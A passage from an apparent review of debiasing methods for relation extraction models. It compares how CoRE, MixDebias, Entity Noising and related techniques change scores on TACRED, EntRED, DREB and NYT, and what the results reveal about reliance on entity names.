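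This selection affects the scores. With CoRE, LUKE scores higher on the filtered examples (69.3) than on the whole test set (61.7), although the filtered examples are supposed to be harder. IRE with CoRE also scores higher on the filtered examples (73.6 against 64.4). If CoRE only made a model ignore names, that would not explain why the model does better where the names mislead.

He and colleagues add that the filtered set has far fewer no_relation examples than TACRED. A model could then raise its score just by predicting relations more often, since there are few no_relation pairs to get wrong. The shortage probably arises because a model given only names often answers no_relation, and the filter removes every example where that answer is correct. The shortage could also favor CoRE's blank term. No_relation is by far the most common label in TACRED, so it should score high on a blank input,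 and subtracting that output makes the model predict relations more often.

Tests that replace entity names are fairer, but they give very different results for CoRE. On EntRED, CoRE raised LUKE's micro F1 from 45.0 to 61.7. On DREB, He and colleagues found that it raised LUKE's score only from 44.40 to 47.87, and IRE's from 50.94 to 55.00.

How the names were chosen can explain much of the difference. The search used to build EntRED favours names that lead the model to a wrong answer, and CoRE subtracts that influence. DREB favours names that give little information about the relation. If the names-only output gives every label the same score, subtracting it lowers all the scores equally, so the answer does not change.

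This also helps explain LUKE's low score on DREB. LUKE may extract a relation only when the names provide some evidence for it, as the document-level systems seemed to when renaming cut their recall. Subtracting the effect of the names can't add that evidence, but training on renamed copies can teach a model to extract relations without it. If misleading names were the main cause of the low score, CoRE should have recovered more of the loss. The evidence isn't conclusive, because He and colleagues measured the bias of the names with a separate network, and LUKE may link those names with relations that the network missed.

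The gain on EntRED isn't clearly due to subtraction either. LUKE scored 61.2 there when given the entity types without subtraction, within half a point of CoRE, which also uses types. IRE's rise from 49.3 to 64.2 is stronger evidence that subtraction helps, since IRE receives types with or without it.

### What the original scores lose

The table shows how each method changed the score on the original test, and the gap between scores on the original and altered tests before and after applying the method.

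| Method | System | Altered test | Change on original | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity Noising | TPLinker | Replaced NYT | −0.4 | 62.4 | 49.1 |
| Entity Noising | TPLinker | Replaced WebNLG | −0.7 | 38.9 | 25.3 |
| EVRT | NCRL | Env-Re-DocRED | −1.8 | 22.3 | 8.6 |
| MixDebias | LUKE | DREB | −0.9 | 26.4 | 7.5 |
| MixDebias | IRE | DREB | +0.7 | 20.3 | 2.0 |
| Bottleneck | RoBERTa | Replaced TACRED | −0.1 | 9.3 | 3.5 |
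| CoRE | LUKE | DREB | −0.8 | 26.4 | 22.2 |

No method lowers the original score by two points or more. This could mean that the original scores never depended much on particular names, or that the methods improve how models handle unfamiliar names without reducing their reliance on familiar ones.

The size of the remaining gap helps to decide between these explanations. With MixDebias, IRE scores 71.99 on TACRED and 70.02 on DREB, so it depends very little on the particular names in TACRED. The names can still help by revealing entity types, which DREB keeps. IRE scored about the same on TACRED with ordinary training, so a model can reach that score without memorised names, though an ordinarily trained one may still use them. This reasoning is weaker for EVRT, because a gap of 8.6 points remains and its TACRED score falls slightly.

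Renamed copies also give the model more varied training data, which weakens the argument because the added variety could raise the original score and hide a loss from giving up the shortcut. He and colleagues could have checked this by training a model on an equal number of copies altered in another way, such as by rewording the context.

On NYT, the second explanation is more likely. Entity Noising leaves a gap of 49 points, and TPLinker still trains on each sentence with its real names nine times out of ten. Its original score also looks too high for a system that extracts only what the sentences state, so a method that stopped it from using names should lower that score by several points. Lee and colleagues report results for only one noising rate on each dataset. Raising the rate on NYT towards 100% would show how far the original score falls when TPLinker can no longer learn the names.
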